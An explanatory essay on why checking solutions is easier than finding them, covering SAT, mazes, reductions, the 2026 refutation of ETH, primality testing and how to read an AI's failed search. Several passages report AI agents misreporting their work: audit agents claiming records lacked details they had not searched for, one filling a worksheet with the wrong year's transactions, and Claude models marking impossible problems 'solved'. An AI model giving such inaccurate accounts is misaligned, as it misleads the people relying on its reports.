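The remaining work depends on the problem as well as the percentage. If the AI draws 90% of a 40-move path, four moves are missing, and most people would find them quickly. If it gives values for 90% of the variables in a formula with 300 variables, 30 are missing, and they have about a billion possible settings. The clauses may narrow these down. In the example formula, making x true forces z to be true. But if the AI proposes making x false, the first clause requires y to be true and the second requires it to be false, so the proposal can't be completed even though the formula has a solution.

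In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will check the rest and record that the proof is incomplete. If the only gap is the proof of one lemma (an intermediate result), the author has shown that the theorem follows from the lemma, but Comparator rejects the proof until someone proves the lemma.

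## Why finding a solution can cost far more than checking one

A SAT formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible settings, because each variable can be true or false. Checking one setting takes a single pass through the formula. The table below compares checking one setting with checking all of them, for formulas with four clauses per variable and three parts per clause, on a computer that checks a billion settings per second.

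| Variables | Parts to read when checking one setting | Possible settings | Time to try every setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 360 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 50 | 600 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,200 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A program doesn't have to try every setting, though. In a version of the problem called 3-SAT, no clause has more than three parts. To make the clause (x or y or z) true, a program can try three cases: x is true; x is false and y is true; or x and y are false and z is true. These cases settle one, two and three variables respectively. Repeating this step with other clauses leads to roughly 1.84ⁿ cases instead of 2ⁿ.

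In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the consultant John D. Cook (2026) describes a better method that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985. Its running time is proportional to the length of the formula times φⁿ, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. For 100 variables, φⁿ is about 8 × 10²⁰. At a billion steps per second, that many steps would take 25,000 years, which is far less than 40 trillion years but still impractical.

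A large number of candidates therefore shows only that trying them all is slow. For some problems, including mazes, a program can avoid nearly all of that work.

### Searching a maze without listing the routes

Breadth-first search solves a maze by labelling cells with their distance from the start. The program labels the start 0, then labels every open cell next to it 1. Next it gives the label 2 to every unlabelled open cell beside a 1, and so on until it finds no more cells to label. In maze A, where the start is at the top left and the exit at the bottom right, the result is:

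```
0 1 2 3
1 # # #
2 3 4 5
3 4 5 6
```

The exit is labelled 6, so the maze has a way out and the shortest route takes six moves. The program finds such a route by tracing backwards from the exit to a neighbouring cell labelled 5, then to one labelled 4, and so on down to 0.

In maze B, which has no gap in the second row, the program labels the top row 0, 1, 2, 3 and then stops. The exit has no label, so there is no way out.

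The search needs at most four looks per cell, or 52 for the 13 open cells of maze A. The number of routes grows much faster than the number of cells. OEIS's *A007764*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, gives the number of routes between opposite corners of an empty square grid that visit no cell twice:

| Grid | Routes | Most looks a breadth-first search needs |
|---|---|---|
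| 4 by 4 | 184 | 64 |
| 7 by 7 | 575,780,564 | 196 |
| 10 by 10 | about 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 400 |

Breadth-first search gives each cell one label instead of listing these routes. One label is enough because the cells reachable from a given cell are the same whichever route led there.

Trying every route through a maze is slow, but visiting every cell is fast and is enough to solve it. Fok and Weld conflate these two kinds of exhaustive search when they group mazes with NP-complete problems as "intractable but easily verifiable".

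### Visiting every cell exactly once

The maze problem becomes much harder if the walker has to visit every open cell exactly once, even if the walk may end anywhere. Itai, Papadimitriou and Szwarcfiter proved in 1982 that deciding whether such a walk exists is NP-complete for grids with holes.

Maze A has such a walk if the walker starts instead in the top right corner, (1,4). The walker goes three cells left and three down, then right, up, right, down, right and up, ending at (3,4). Anyone can check this by ticking off the 13 open cells.

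Distance labels no longer help to find the walk, because what the walker can still do depends on where they have been. For example, two walkers may both reach (3,3) by different routes. One came through (3,1), (4,1), (4,2) and (3,2), and can finish by visiting the three remaining cells. The other came through (3,1), (3,2), (4,2) and (4,3), and can never reach (4,1) because they have already visited both cells next to it.

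A program could keep a separate record for each combination of a position and a set of visited cells. But n cells form 2ⁿ possible sets, which is 8,192 for the 13 open cells of maze A and more than 10¹⁵ for 50 cells. More efficient methods exist, but nobody has found one that runs in polynomial time on every grid.

Finding the longest route that repeats no cell is at least as hard as finding one that visits every open cell. A route that repeats no cell visits all the open cells if it has one move fewer than the number of open cells, so a fast method for finding the longest route would also find a route through every cell, if one exists. Finding the shortest route takes only a breadth-first search.

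### Reductions

Computer scientists use reductions to compare the difficulty of two problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time method that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Anyone with a fast method for B can then solve A quickly by translating the instance and solving the translation.

Three-colouring has a simple reduction to SAT. For each region and each colour, create a variable that is true if the region has that colour. Then write one clause for each region and three for each border. For Belgium and its border with France, the clauses are:

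```
Belgium has a colour:   (B-red or B-green or B-blue)
They are not both red:  (not B-red or not F-red)
Nor both green:         (not B-green or not F-green)
Nor both blue:          (not B-blue or not F-blue)
```

The map of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland has five regions and seven borders, so its formula has 15 variables and 5 + 3 × 7 = 26 clauses. The colouring from the previous section sets B-red, S-red, F-blue, G-green and I-green to true and the other ten variables to false, which makes the formula true.

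The translation also works in reverse, since any setting that makes the formula true yields a legal colouring. If the setting gives a region two colours, either works, because the border clauses ensure that neither matches a neighbour's colour.

Adding Luxembourg, which borders Belgium, France and Germany, brings the formula to 18 variables and 36 clauses. No setting makes this larger formula true, because these four countries all border one another and would need four colours.

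This reduction shows that SAT is at least as hard as three-colouring, but not that three-colouring is hard. The ordinary maze problem also reduces to SAT, even though it is easy. To show that three-colouring is hard, one has to turn formulas into colouring problems.

The usual construction starts with three points, all joined to each other. Their colours stand for "true", "false" and "neutral". Each variable x becomes two points, "x" and "not x". Lines join these points to each other and to the neutral point, so one must have the "true" colour and the other the "false" colour. Each clause becomes a small group of extra points that has a legal colouring only if at least one part of the clause has the "true" colour. The finished graph has a three-colouring exactly when some setting of the variables makes the formula true.

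### How one problem can stand for all of NP

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP has a reduction to SAT. Leonid Levin published an equivalent result independently in 1973.

The proof relies on the fact that every problem in NP has a fast checker. The checker runs in simple steps, each of which changes a few bits of memory. The reduction creates a variable for each bit at each step. Some clauses fix the starting bits that describe the instance, but leave the certificate's bits free. Others require each step to follow from the one before, and a final clause requires the checker to accept. The formula can therefore be satisfied exactly when some certificate passes the check. Because the checker runs in polynomial time, the formula has polynomial length.

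SAT was the first problem known to be NP-complete. In 1972 Richard Karp used reductions to show that 21 problems were NP-complete, including colouring a graph with a given number of colours and finding a round trip that visits every point of a graph once. Researchers have since identified thousands more. A polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for every problem in NP.

Nobody has shown the ordinary maze problem to be NP-complete. If someone did, breadth-first search would be the basis of a fast method for SAT, three-colouring and every other NP-complete problem.

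### P versus NP

P is the class of yes/no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. If a program can check a problem's solutions in polynomial time, can a program also find out in polynomial time whether one exists?

Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. Most researchers believe that they differ. In William Gasarch's polls, the share who thought so rose from 61% of 100 respondents in 2001 to 88% of 124 in 2018.

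If P and NP were equal and the algorithm for solving NP problems were fast in practice, a program could factor large numbers and break the encryption systems that rely on factoring being hard. It could also find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. When the Clay Mathematics Institute announced seven prizes of a million dollars each in 2000, complexity theorists joked that a proof of P = NP would win all seven, as Lance Fortnow recalls in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog. The one-sidedness of NP problems would also disappear, since programs could settle "no" answers as quickly as "yes" answers.

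Many people have looked for a fast method for SAT and failed, which is one reason to doubt that P = NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) notes this but gives more weight to the fact that a fast method for SAT would yield fast methods for every other problem in NP. Moshe Vardi argued in 2002 that failed attempts are weak evidence, because researchers had only begun to explore the possible algorithms. His argument has looked stronger since October 2026, when a related belief about SAT turned out to be false.

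### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P and NP differ, SAT might take far fewer than 2ⁿ steps, because many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a more specific conjecture about 3-SAT, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest formulas with n variables.

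Exhaustive search takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the 1985 method reduces this to about 2^(0.694n). Under the hypothesis, further improvements could not lower the multiplier of n below some fixed positive number.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently disproved the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI announced its result ten days later, and both companies produced Lean proofs. Both algorithms count the variable settings that make a formula true, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

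Other researchers soon found simpler proofs. John D. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that one proof, by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, is self-contained and 18 pages long. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas were their own.

#### What 2^o(n) means

The new algorithms run in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) is a quantity that approaches zero as a fraction of n as n grows. So for any multiplier ε above 0, they take fewer than 2^(εn) steps once n is large enough. This contradicts the hypothesis, which requires some fixed ε above 0 for which no algorithm is that fast.

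A running time of 2^o(n) can still be far worse than polynomial. For example, 2^√n is a running time of this kind, because √n becomes a smaller fraction of n as n grows. The next table shows 2^√n as a power of 2 beside a polynomial and a truly exponential running time.

| n | n³ | 2^√n | 2^(n/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 2²⁰ | 2¹⁰ | 2¹⁰ |
| 10,000 | about 2⁴⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1,000,000 | about 2⁶⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

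The disproof therefore leaves P versus NP open. The hypothesis implies that P and NP differ, but disproving it doesn't show that they are equal, because 3-SAT may still need more than polynomial time.

OpenAI's algorithm is much slower than 2^√n. Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where m is the number of clauses. The first factor is a polynomial, and each O allows for a constant that does not depend on n or m. The important part is log log n / √log n, the fraction that multiplies n in the exponent. It approaches zero, but very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 when n is 65,536. It falls to one half only when n is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, and the hidden constant may delay any saving further.

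#### No use on any real computer

Szeider calculated how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than try every setting. The version that achieves the stated running time only does an exhaustive search on formulas with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe. The version in the main text of OpenAI's paper only does an exhaustive search on formulas with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables, a number with about three billion digits.

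No computer could store a formula large enough for either version to save any work. The calculation applies only to OpenAI's algorithm, and later ones may save work on smaller formulas. Fortnow nevertheless predicts that no version will ever beat the methods people already use to solve SAT problems in practice.

#### Other NP-complete problems

Whether the result helps with another problem depends on how that problem reduces to 3-SAT. Three-colouring a graph with n points reduces to a formula with 3n variables and at most three parts per clause. Tripling n doesn't matter here, so three-colouring also has a 2^o(n) method.

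The travelling salesman problem is to decide whether a round trip through n cities can be shorter than a given length. A natural translation into a formula has a variable for each pairing of a city with a position in the trip, so 50 cities need at least 2,500 variables. The saving on such a formula is far too small to make up for its size. Fortnow explains that the best methods still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

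Older texts often say that NP-complete problems probably take exponential time. Fok and Weld, writing before the disproof, say that finding a solution to one "likely takes exponential time". Most researchers still believe this if "exponential" just means "more than polynomial", but it is false for 3-SAT in the stricter sense of 2ᶜⁿ for a fixed c.

Some NP-complete problems can be solved in subexponential time. In the late 1970s Richard Lipton and Robert Tarjan showed that any flat map with n regions can be split into two much smaller parts by removing a number of regions proportional to √n. A program can try every colouring of the removed regions and, for each one, treat the two parts separately in the same way. This finds a three-colouring of the map, if one exists, in 2^O(√n) steps. However, nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers think there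 is none.

The disproof also affects theorems that assume ETH is true. One concerns finding k people in a network of n who all know one another. Trying every group of k takes about nᵏ steps, and researchers had proved that no method could do much better if ETH was true. They can no longer use this theorem to rule out a faster method, but there may still be none, because a false assumption can lead to a true conclusion.

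### VP and VNP

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a Lean-verified proof that two related classes, VP and VNP, are different, as Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. Quanta Magazine describes VP and VNP as counterparts of P and NP in which the variables can take many values, such as any fraction, instead of only 0 and 1.

Both proofs concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the permanent is ad + bc. The better-known determinant is ad − bc. Both formulas have many more terms for larger tables, but there is a fast way to compute the determinant. The new proofs show that there is no comparably fast way to compute the permanent by arithmetic alone.

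Suppose the rows of a matrix are workers, the columns are jobs, and each entry is 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 if not. The permanent is then the number of ways to give each worker a different job that they can do. A program can quickly find one such assignment if there is one, but nobody knows a fast way to count them all.

Many complexity theorists saw Valiant's conjecture as a step towards P versus NP, but proving it has not settled that question. The theorem applies to methods that only do arithmetic on the entries. An ordinary program can also use a number's individual digits to choose its next step, and the proofs do not rule out a fast program of that kind.

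### Hard problems with easy instances

Polynomial time and NP-completeness concern the hardest instances of each size and don't determine how hard a typical instance is. Engineers regularly use SAT solvers on formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables or more, for example to look for faults in chip designs.

Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out which other values that guess forces. If it reaches a contradiction, it finds the guesses responsible and adds a new clause that rules out the same combination in future. Take the formula from the previous section:

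(x or y)(x or not y)(not x or z).

If the solver guesses that x is false, the first two clauses require y to be both true and false. So x must be true, and the solver finds a solution after one wrong guess.

If these three clauses belonged to a formula with 100 variables, the same contradiction would let the solver rule out half of all the settings, about 6 × 10²⁹, without trying any of them individually. Formulas from engineering often contain many short chains like this.

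Other formulas are hard despite being small. For example, a formula with 420 variables can encode the claim that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with no two sharing a hole. A person sees at once that this is impossible, but a standard CDCL solver can fail to solve it in a reasonable time because the steps it uses cannot express the simple counting argument.

Difficulty also depends on the ratio of clauses to variables. In the 1990s researchers tested solvers on random 3-SAT formulas and found that the hardest had about 4.3 clauses per variable. A formula with far fewer clauses usually has many solutions, so the solver soon finds one, while with far more clauses the solver reaches contradictions early.

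Encryption needs problems that are hard in nearly every case, since a code that is hard to break only in rare cases protects almost nobody. A proof that P and NP differ would show only that every method for an NP-complete problem is slow on some instances, which is not enough to guarantee that secure codes exist.

In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow writes that few practical tasks other than breaking codes would still require P = NP. So a scheduling problem's being NP-complete is not a good reason to doubt an AI's claim to have solved one particular case. The schedule may have been easy to find, and a person can check it either way.

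## What a failed solution does and does not show

A proposed solution that passes every test settles the question. One that fails a test may leave the question almost as open as before.

For example, the path that runs into the blocked cell (2,4) fails both in maze A, which has a way out, and in maze B, which has none.

A failed certificate does not show that no certificate exists, because another path may still work. The blocked cell (2,4) rules out this path and every other path that enters it, but the eight routes that solve maze A go through (2,1) instead.

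In published mathematics, too, a failed argument does not show that its conclusion is false. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The error left the claims unproved but did not refute them.

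### Right for the wrong reason

Suppose an AI correctly says that maze A has a way out but offers as evidence the illegal path through (2,4), which proves nothing. Fok and Weld call this being "right for the wrong reason" and describe two problems with it. The person may reject the correct answer because the explanation is wrong. A more careful person will see that the answer could still be right, but then has to solve the maze from scratch, so the AI has saved them no time.

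On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis has many consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another author's 940-page draft proof of it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that readers using AI models found apparent problems in the draft within hours. Even if all of those problems are real, the hypothesis is still true, because the Lean proof does not depend on the draft.

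### When failure is evidence

A failure to find a solution is some evidence that none exists if the solver usually finds one when there is one. When a friend who nearly always finds the way out of a maze gives up on this one, that is a reason to suspect that there is no way out. It is hardly a reason if the friend usually gets lost.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let N mean that the maze has no solution, S that it has one, and F that the solver fails to produce a path that passes the check. Then

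P(N given F) = P(F given N) × P(N) / [P(F given N) × P(N) + P(F given S) × P(S)].

If a maze has no solution (N), no path can pass a sound check, so the solver always fails (F) and P(F given N) is 1. If the solver finds a path in a fraction p of solvable mazes (S), P(F given S) is 1 − p. When P(N) and P(S) are both one half, Bayes' rule gives P(N given F) = 1 / (2 − p).

If a solver succeeds in 90% of solvable mazes, its failure raises the probability that a maze has no solution from 50% to 1/1.1, or about 91%. If it succeeds in only 20% of them, its failure raises that probability to 1/1.8, or about 56%.

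The same rule is easier to use with odds. A failure multiplies the odds of "no solution" by 1 / (1 − p), which is 10 for the better solver and 1.25 for the worse one. If 99 mazes in 100 have a way out, the odds of "no solution" start at 1 to 99, and a failure by the better solver raises them only to 10 to 99. The probability that the maze has a way out is still about 91%.

A failed search proves that no solution exists only if p = 1. A correct breadth-first search that runs to the end has p = 1, so the missing label on the exit of maze B proves that no path reaches it.

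### The same calculation with 1,000 mazes

Suppose the better solver tries 1,000 mazes, 500 of which have a way out. It finds a path in 450 of them, and a person checks each path. It answers "no" for the other 550, which is correct for 500 and wrong for the 50 where it missed a path. The table adds the worse solver and a set in which most mazes have a way out.

| | 500 solvable, p = 0.9 | 500 solvable, p = 0.2 | 900 solvable, p = 0.9 |
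|---|---|---|---|
| Proven "yes" answers | 450 | 100 | 810 |
| "No" answers | 550 | 900 | 190 |
| Wrong "no" answers | 50 | 400 | 90 |
| Share of "no" answers that are wrong | 9% | 44% | 47% |
| Accuracy over all 1,000 | 95% | 60% | 91% |

Checking has removed every error from the "yes" answers, so all the remaining errors are among the "no" answers. A solver with an overall accuracy of 95% is therefore more reliable than that when it gives a checked "yes" and less reliable when it gives a "no". In the last column, the solver is 91% accurate overall, but almost half of its "no" answers are wrong.

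Fok and Weld describe a policy that fits this pattern, in which someone who knows that an AI rarely gives a false "yes" can accept its positive answers and scrutinise only the negative ones. With mazes, a person can rule out a false "yes" by checking the solution, whatever the AI's record.

The least reliable part of the calculation is p, the probability that the solver finds a path when one exists. A success rate of 90% is an average over some collection of mazes, and the maze in question may be harder than most of them. A solver might find a path in every solvable small maze but in only half of the solvable large ones. For a large maze, p is then 50%, and a failure raises the probability that no path exists from 50% to 67%, not 91%.

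### How common the certificates are

For a solver that tries candidates at random, p depends on how common certificates are. If a fraction f of the candidates are certificates, t random tries all miss with probability (1 − f)ᵗ.

One question can have both rare and common certificates. A divisor proves that a number is composite, but 8,633 is 89 × 97, so only two of the 8,630 numbers from 2 to 8,631 divide it, and a random guess would almost certainly miss both. The Miller-Rabin test looks for a far more common kind of certificate. For an odd number n, one trial works like this:

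1. Write n − 1 as 2ᵏ × m, where m is odd.
2. Choose a random number x from 2 to n − 2.
3. Calculate xᵐ and square it k − 1 times, keeping only the remainder on division by n at each stage.
4. If the first remainder is 1, or if any of the k remainders is n − 1, then n passes. Otherwise n is composite.

A prime n always passes. By Fermat's little theorem, squaring the last remainder once more gives 1. Because n is prime, the only remainders whose square is 1 are 1 and n − 1, so if we work backwards from that final 1, we either reach n − 1 or find that every remainder is 1.

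For n = 25, n − 1 = 2³ × 3. With x = 2, the remainders are 8, 14 and 21, which proves that 25 is composite without revealing its divisor. With x = 7, they are 18, 24 and 1, and 25 passes because 24 is n − 1. Of the 22 candidates from 2 to 23, only 7 and 18 let 25 pass. For 8,633, only 20 of the 8,630 candidates let it pass.

Michael Rabin proved that at least three quarters of the candidates expose any odd composite number above 9, a bound set out in *Lectures notes on number theory for computer science* (2026). Such a number therefore passes ten random trials with probability at most 4⁻¹⁰, less than one in a million. This bound applies even to a number chosen to be difficult, because the randomness is in the choice of x, whereas the 90% for the maze solver is an average.

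The test is still one-sided. *Four primality testing algorithms* (2008) describes it as strictly a "compositeness test" because it can prove that a number is composite, but passing it is only strong evidence that the number is prime.

#### From survival to probability

A composite number has a 4⁻¹⁰ chance of passing ten trials. The chance that a number that passes is composite is different, because it also depends on how common primes are, and most large numbers are composite. *Finding Large Primes* (2017) applies Bayes' rule to randomly chosen large numbers and finds that passing four trials gives only 32% confidence that a number is prime. Discarding the obviously composite numbers first raises this to 91%.

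These percentages are too pessimistic because they are based on the assumption that every composite number passes as often as Rabin's bound allows. Most pass far less often, as 8,633 does. *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (2023) reports that if a random odd number of 500 binary digits passes a single trial, the probability that it is composite is extremely small. That result applies only to numbers chosen at random, so Rabin's bound is the safe one to use for a number from someone with a reason to deceive.

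#### When surviving becomes a proof

Passing every trial is a proof if the trials cover a list that must contain a certificate whenever one exists. *Four primality testing algorithms* gives such a list. If the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true, every odd composite number n fails the test for some x below 2(log n)², where log is the natural logarithm. For a 300-digit number, that means about 950,000 candidates, which a computer can try one by one.

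Until November 2026, this proved primality only if the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, then unproved, was assumed. Alpöge's result removed that assumption. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda both accepted the proof.

The practical gain is small. In 2002, Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time test that proves a number prime without any such assumption, and Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new proof changes nothing for cryptography.

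#### One solution among 2⁵⁰

A formula with 50 variables has about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ possible settings. If exactly one of them is a solution, a billion random tries would find it with a probability of less than one in a million. So if the formula is equally likely to have one solution or none, a billion failed tries raise the chance that no solution exists from 50% to 50.00002%. By comparison, a single pass in the Miller-Rabin test raises the chance that a number is prime from 50% to at least 80%.

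A billion failed attempts at one problem can be much weaker evidence that no solution exists than a single failed attempt at another. The number of failures means little without an estimate of how often an attempt would succeed if a solution existed.

### Repeated attempts and selected failures

After an AI fails once, the obvious next step is to ask again. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of finding a path in a solvable maze, ten attempts would all fail in only 11% of solvable mazes (0.8¹⁰). Ten failures by the weak solver would then be about as strong evidence that a maze has no path as one failure by the strong solver.

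But attempts by the same AI are not independent. Suppose it always succeeds on half of the solvable mazes and never on the other half, perhaps because it misreads a certain kind of junction. If the chance that a maze has no solution starts at 50%, the first failure raises it to 67%, and nine more failures on the same maze add nothing. If each attempt instead had an independent 50% chance of solving any solvable maze, ten failures would raise it to 99.9%.

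*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) models a less extreme version of this. Each question has its own hidden success probability, and attempts on it are independent only if that probability is known. Each new failure then suggests both that the question is hard for this model and that it may have no answer.

The effect is large in practice. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a test in which coding agents attempt each chain of 20 requests eight times. The models completed 39% to 67% of chains on an average attempt. If every chain had been equally hard and the attempts independent, even the weakest model would have completed 98% of the chains at least once. The models actually completed 60% to 84% at least once.

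Asking a different model helps less than it would if models failed independently. When two models both failed on the same chain, they first went wrong at the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with the 5.4% expected by chance.

*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough correction for correlated attempts. If the successes of any two attempts have a correlation of ρ, then k attempts are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, eight attempts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and the equivalent number never reaches two, however many attempts are made.

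#### Who chooses the candidates

A list of failures is also weak evidence if the AI chose what to put on it. Anyone can draw a hundred illegal paths through a maze that has a way out. An AI could produce such a list whether or not the maze is solvable, so the list does not favour either answer.

Even the Miller-Rabin bound does not apply if the person who wants to be convinced does not control the random choices. An AI could truthfully report that 8,633 passed ten trials if it had picked all ten candidates from the 20 that let the number pass. The person should choose the candidates, or have a trusted program choose them, after the AI has named the number.

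An AI can give a misleading report of a search without intending to deceive. In *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), eleven AI models completed audit worksheets from sets of company records that averaged 179 files. Auditors who reviewed the results found cases where an agent had looked only at the most obvious document and concluded that the details were unavailable. In one case, the agent read a schedule of shipments that lacked the necessary detail, but the full shipping log contained it. The agent could truthfully report that it had not found the detail, but it had searched too little to conclude that the records did not contain it.

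### Robots that search for a path

Robotics has a well-studied version of the maze in which the standard search methods can find a path but cannot show that none exists. A robot arm with six joints has to move from one pose to another without hitting anything. Each pose is a point in a six-dimensional space, with one dimension per joint, and the poses in which the arm would hit something are the walls.

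Breadth-first search would need a grid. With 100 positions for each joint, the grid would have 10¹² cells and would still only approximate the real movements. Engineers often use sampling-based planners instead. These planners pick poses, usually at random, and discard those in which the arm hits something. They then join nearby poses with short movements that they have checked for collisions, and stop when a chain of these movements leads from the start to the goal. A person or a program can check the finished path.

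If there is no path, the planner has no natural point at which to stop. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) defines a complete planner as one that either finds a path or concludes that none exists. Most planners have only a weaker property called probabilistic completeness. *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2023) gives the usual definition, which is that the planner will find a solution if one exists "when time goes to infinity". Under this definition, failing to find a path in any finite time does not show that none exists.

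*Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (2011) also restricts the promise to problems with a path that stays at least some fixed distance from every obstacle. If the arm can get through only by touching both sides of a gap, the planner may never find that path.

Narrow gaps are hard to find for the same reason that rare solutions are. Suppose the planner needs a sample inside a gap that takes up 1% of each joint's range. With two joints, the gap fills one part in 10,000 of the space, and a million random samples would almost certainly hit it. With six joints, it fills one part in 10¹², and even a billion samples would have only about a one in a thousand chance of hitting it.

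Some planners use a fixed pattern of samples instead of random ones, which makes their failures more informative. According to *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (2024), such a failure means that either no path exists or every path runs through narrow passages. That may be enough for an engineer whose robot should avoid narrow passages anyway. Other programs estimate the probability that no path exists from how long they have gone without finding a useful new sample. To be certain that no path exists, the engineer needs a separate method to prove that obstacles cut the start off from the goal, as row 2 does in maze B.

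### What to do after a failed check

One option is to ask the AI for another solution, preferably after telling it which rule the first one broke. Every attempt has to pass the same tests, so asking again risks a false "yes" only if the checker is faulty, in which case each attempt is another chance to hit the fault. Asking again makes most sense while the attempts keep changing. If the AI draws the same path through the same wall three times, it has probably misread the maze, and redrawing the maze or trying another program is likely to help more than asking a fourth time.

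A person can also solve the problem without the AI, which is more worthwhile the more solutions the AI tends to miss. Suppose a thorough search by hand takes ten minutes per maze and never misses a path. Searching the 550 mazes that the better solver left as "no" would take about 92 hours and find 50 paths, or one every 110 minutes. For the worse solver, searching 900 mazes would take 150 hours and find 400 paths, or one every 22.5 minutes.

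If the person suspects that there is no solution, they can ask the AI to prove it. Failed attempts are not a proof unless they cover every case, and the AI may be unable to give a proof even when it is right that no solution exists.

The person may also leave the question open and record what the search covered. Others can check and build on the claim "no path found in ten minutes with two programs", but the search does not yet justify the claim "no path exists". AI agents do not always do this by themselves. Huang and colleagues list a reluctance to leave items open among the recurring errors in their audit tasks. In one case, a procedure called for transactions from after the financial year ended. The agent did not have those records, so it filled in the worksheet with transactions from the year itself instead of noting that it could not carry out the procedure.

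## How far to trust an AI that says there is no solution

An AI that returns no path for a maze may be giving any of three answers:

- "I found none" reports a failed search. It can be true even if the maze has a way out.
- "There is none" claims that every path fails, but gives the person nothing to check.
- "There is none, because blocked cells fill row 2" makes the same claim and adds a proof of unsolvability.

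When an AI says there is no solution, it is often unclear whether it means that none exists or only that it found none. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a model's reasoning as the model writes and sends back any errors it finds. If the model needs more than five corrections, the system prints "No solution". This stops it from returning a solution that breaks a rule, but the message means only that the system found no valid solution. Someone who sees it under a maze could easily conclude that the maze has no way out.

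### Recent models on impossible problems

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models around the end of September 2026 on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair had a solution. The other differed in a single number or assumption, which made the situation it described impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down, and the loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge at that end measured a downward movement of 2.84 mm.

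The prompt did not warn the models that a problem might be impossible. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and it counted as a rejection if the status was "cannot solve" or it gave no answer. The table shows some of the results alongside scores on a separate set of 25 solvable problems.

| Model | Solvable problems solved (of 25) | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) |
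|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 |

A model's skill at solving problems is a poor guide to whether it will identify an impossible one. Opus 4.8 solved more problems than GPT-5.5 but rejected a quarter as many impossible ones.

The ten rejections by gpt-oss-120b are less impressive than they look, because it also rejected 14 of the 30 solvable versions. Each time, it cited the difficulty of doing the calculation by hand, so its "cannot solve" meant only that it had not found a solution. The other 13 models named the actual flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections, which gave the reader a specific reason to check.

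Three recent Claude models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, made a different mistake. They failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies, although all 12 pointed out the flaw. In 11 of them, the model solved a corrected version and then marked the original "solved". A program that read only the status, and not the whole reply, would miss this. Eight of the 12 came from the beam problems, where ignoring the gauge is a natural way to fix the problem, so other kinds of problem might produce fewer such replies.

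The status options also affected the results. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems, compared with 9 in a run with the old options. But it solved only 19 of the 30 solvable versions, compared with 24, and wrongly rejected two, compared with none.

Results also varied between runs with identical prompts. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three runs, then only 12 in a fourth about a day later. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or its results normally vary that much.

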